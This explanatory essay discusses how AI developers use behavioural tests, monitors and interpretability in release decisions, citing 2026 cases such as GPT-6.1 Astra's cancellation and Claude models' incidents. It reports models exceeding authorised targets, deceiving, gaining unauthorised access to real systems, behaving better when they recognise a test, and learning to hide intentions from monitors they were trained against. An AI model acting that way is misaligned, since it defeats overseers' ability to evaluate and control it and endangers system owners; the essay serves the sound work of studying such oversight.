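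A reliable monitor is difficult to build because serious misbehaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations, a monitor that catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless ones will correctly flag 90 conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. More than 99% of its alarms will be false, and it will still miss ten dangerous conversations. It could help choose which conversations a second system should examine, but a developer couldn't safely depend on it alone.

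### What decided recent releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. The evidence is mainly tests of behaviour. One test gave the models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the systems they were authorised to target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

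OpenAI designed that test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and a period of restricted use inside the company. A test based on a known incident is valuable, but a developer may also train its next model to avoid that kind of incident, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

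Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

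These reasons concern the model's behaviour, and OpenAI didn't justify the decision by saying it couldn't explain the model. Written reasoning may still have helped the company identify the deception, since a false statement looks more like deception when the model's own notes contradict it.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities. Before its own staff could use the model widely as an agent, the model had to undergo 24 hours of alignment testing. *Section 4a* reports that interpretability specialists took part in the review that followed, so interpretability work had a formal place in the process.

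When Anthropic later deployed Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

| Model | Written reasoning or internal analysis | Behaviour or capability | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning became harder to monitor | Fewer violations than its predecessor in tests | Released it with additional monitoring |
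| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not among the reported reasons | More deception and more actions beyond its instructions | Cancelled the release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of concealment that the reasoning left out | Very strong capabilities | Withheld general release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not among the reported reasons for the new rating | Incidents involving Claude models in cybersecurity tests | Deployed it with a higher risk rating |

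The incidents also show that publishing a description of a flaw achieves little by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in a supplier's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth case, a model took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

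Anthropic blames poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in the models in earlier system cards. Readers of those cards could have known about the faults, but the test environments still needed controls that would work when the faults appeared.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, suggest a strict test for whether an explanation matters. The explanation should lead people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. They argue that interpretability research has rarely had this kind of practical effect, partly because journals and conferences accept papers that don't demonstrate one. None of the four public accounts shows an explanation reversing a release decision. But an explanation could have influenced the safeguards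 or the choice of tests, and companies don't publish all their discussions.

### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests will make a model look safer than it is in real use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length.

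In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the runs where it doesn't recognise the test would provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The table assumes that these runs are otherwise representative of real use, and shows what an approver could conclude from 300 runs without a failure.

| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Informative runs | Failure rate that the results can't rule out (95% confidence) |
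|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% |
| 41.1% | 177 | 1.7% |
| 95% | 15 | 18% |

If the model recognises 41.1% of test runs, the loss of evidence is modest, and the developer can make up for it by running more tests. If it recognises 95%, the developer would need 6,000 runs to learn as much as it would from 300 that the model didn't recognise. The unrecognised runs might also be mostly simple tasks with little opportunity for misbehaviour. But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so a high rate of test awareness doesn't prove hidden misbehaviour.

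Anthropic found that test awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and not always verbalised. Counting the times a model mentions a test would miss some of it, so researchers look for it in the activations. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how Anthropic then suppresses these internal signals to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

One way to do this is to collect activations from prompts that look like tests and from prompts that look like ordinary use. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d, which researchers can subtract as the model works:

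new activation = old activation − c × d

where c sets the strength of the change. If the model starts to misbehave more often, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. This is perhaps the clearest example of internal analysis giving an approver information that the original test scores couldn't. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites the work as an influence on his team's approach.

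The direction might represent something related to testing, such as fictional or suspicious content, and the model might recognise tests in other, undiscovered ways. Changing activations can also make a model behave strangely for unrelated reasons, so researchers need to compare the result with random changes of the same size. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary test runs, 1.2% of runs with random changes and 3% of runs with the test signal suppressed. An approver should plan for a rate nearer 3% than 1%. If all three rates were 1%, the result would be somewhat reassuring, but the researchers might have suppressed the wrong thing.

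Developers can also make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its internal coding tasks. A restricted release goes further because the model is doing real work, but it also exposes real systems to the model's mistakes, so the developer needs evidence from tests first.

### The case for and against using them as grounds for approval

The best argument for giving internal analysis a role in approval is that behavioural tests can't cover every use. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can audit a model for backdoors by testing its outputs alone. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which testers may never try. Orgad and colleagues also argue that alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, which may differ between two models with the same test results.

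Internal analysis only partly solves this problem. Methods that read activations show only what happens on the prompts researchers choose, so they may also miss a backdoor if nobody enters the trigger. They help more when a model behaves well on one of these prompts for the wrong reason, as it might if it recognises that it is being tested.

The same methods are much better at justifying a delay than an approval. Suppose that 10% of candidate models have a serious hidden problem, and that an internal audit detects it in half of those models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

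| Result of the audit | Chance that the model has the hidden problem |
|---|---|
| Before the audit | 10% |
| Audit finds a problem | 53% |
| Audit finds nothing | 5.5% |

An alarm is a strong reason to stop and investigate. A clean result lowers the estimated risk by almost half, to 5.5%, which could still be far too high for a powerful model. Nobody knows the real figures, but developers could estimate them by planting faults, as in the experiment with the deliberately misaligned model.

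A clean result is also weaker evidence if the developer used the same tool during training. Adjusting a model until the monitor stops raising alarms may remove the bad behaviour, or it may only teach the model to avoid the signs that the monitor recognises. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, repeated training against a monitor was one of the kinds of help that allowed models to hide their intentions. A developer that wants to use a tool's results as evidence for release should keep at least one version of the tool out of training.

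Simpler methods may work just as well. Orgad and colleagues cite a comparison in which careful prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. An approver should ask what an internal analysis found that a good behavioural test would have missed. There is a convincing answer when the finding is that a model recognised a test without saying so, but there may not be one for many other findings.

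Outside reviewers have a harder time because most internal methods require a model's weights, which developers of the most capable models usually keep secret. In March 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR an unredacted version of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

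Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less evidence for their later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can judge whether its argument makes sense, but they can't rerun the experiment or look for findings the developer left out. Jackson objects more generally to leaving release decisions to the company that built the model, though he thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

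A lender that buys access to a language model has even less information. It can read the system card, ask the model for self-explanations and perhaps see a summary of its reasoning, but it usually can't examine the activations. The lender may learn from the card that the model tends to exceed its instructions. It then has to test whether its own assistant does this, for example with a customer request that the assistant can complete only by opening another customer's file. If the assistant opens the file, the lender should block that access in its software, even if the model gives a good reason for opening it.
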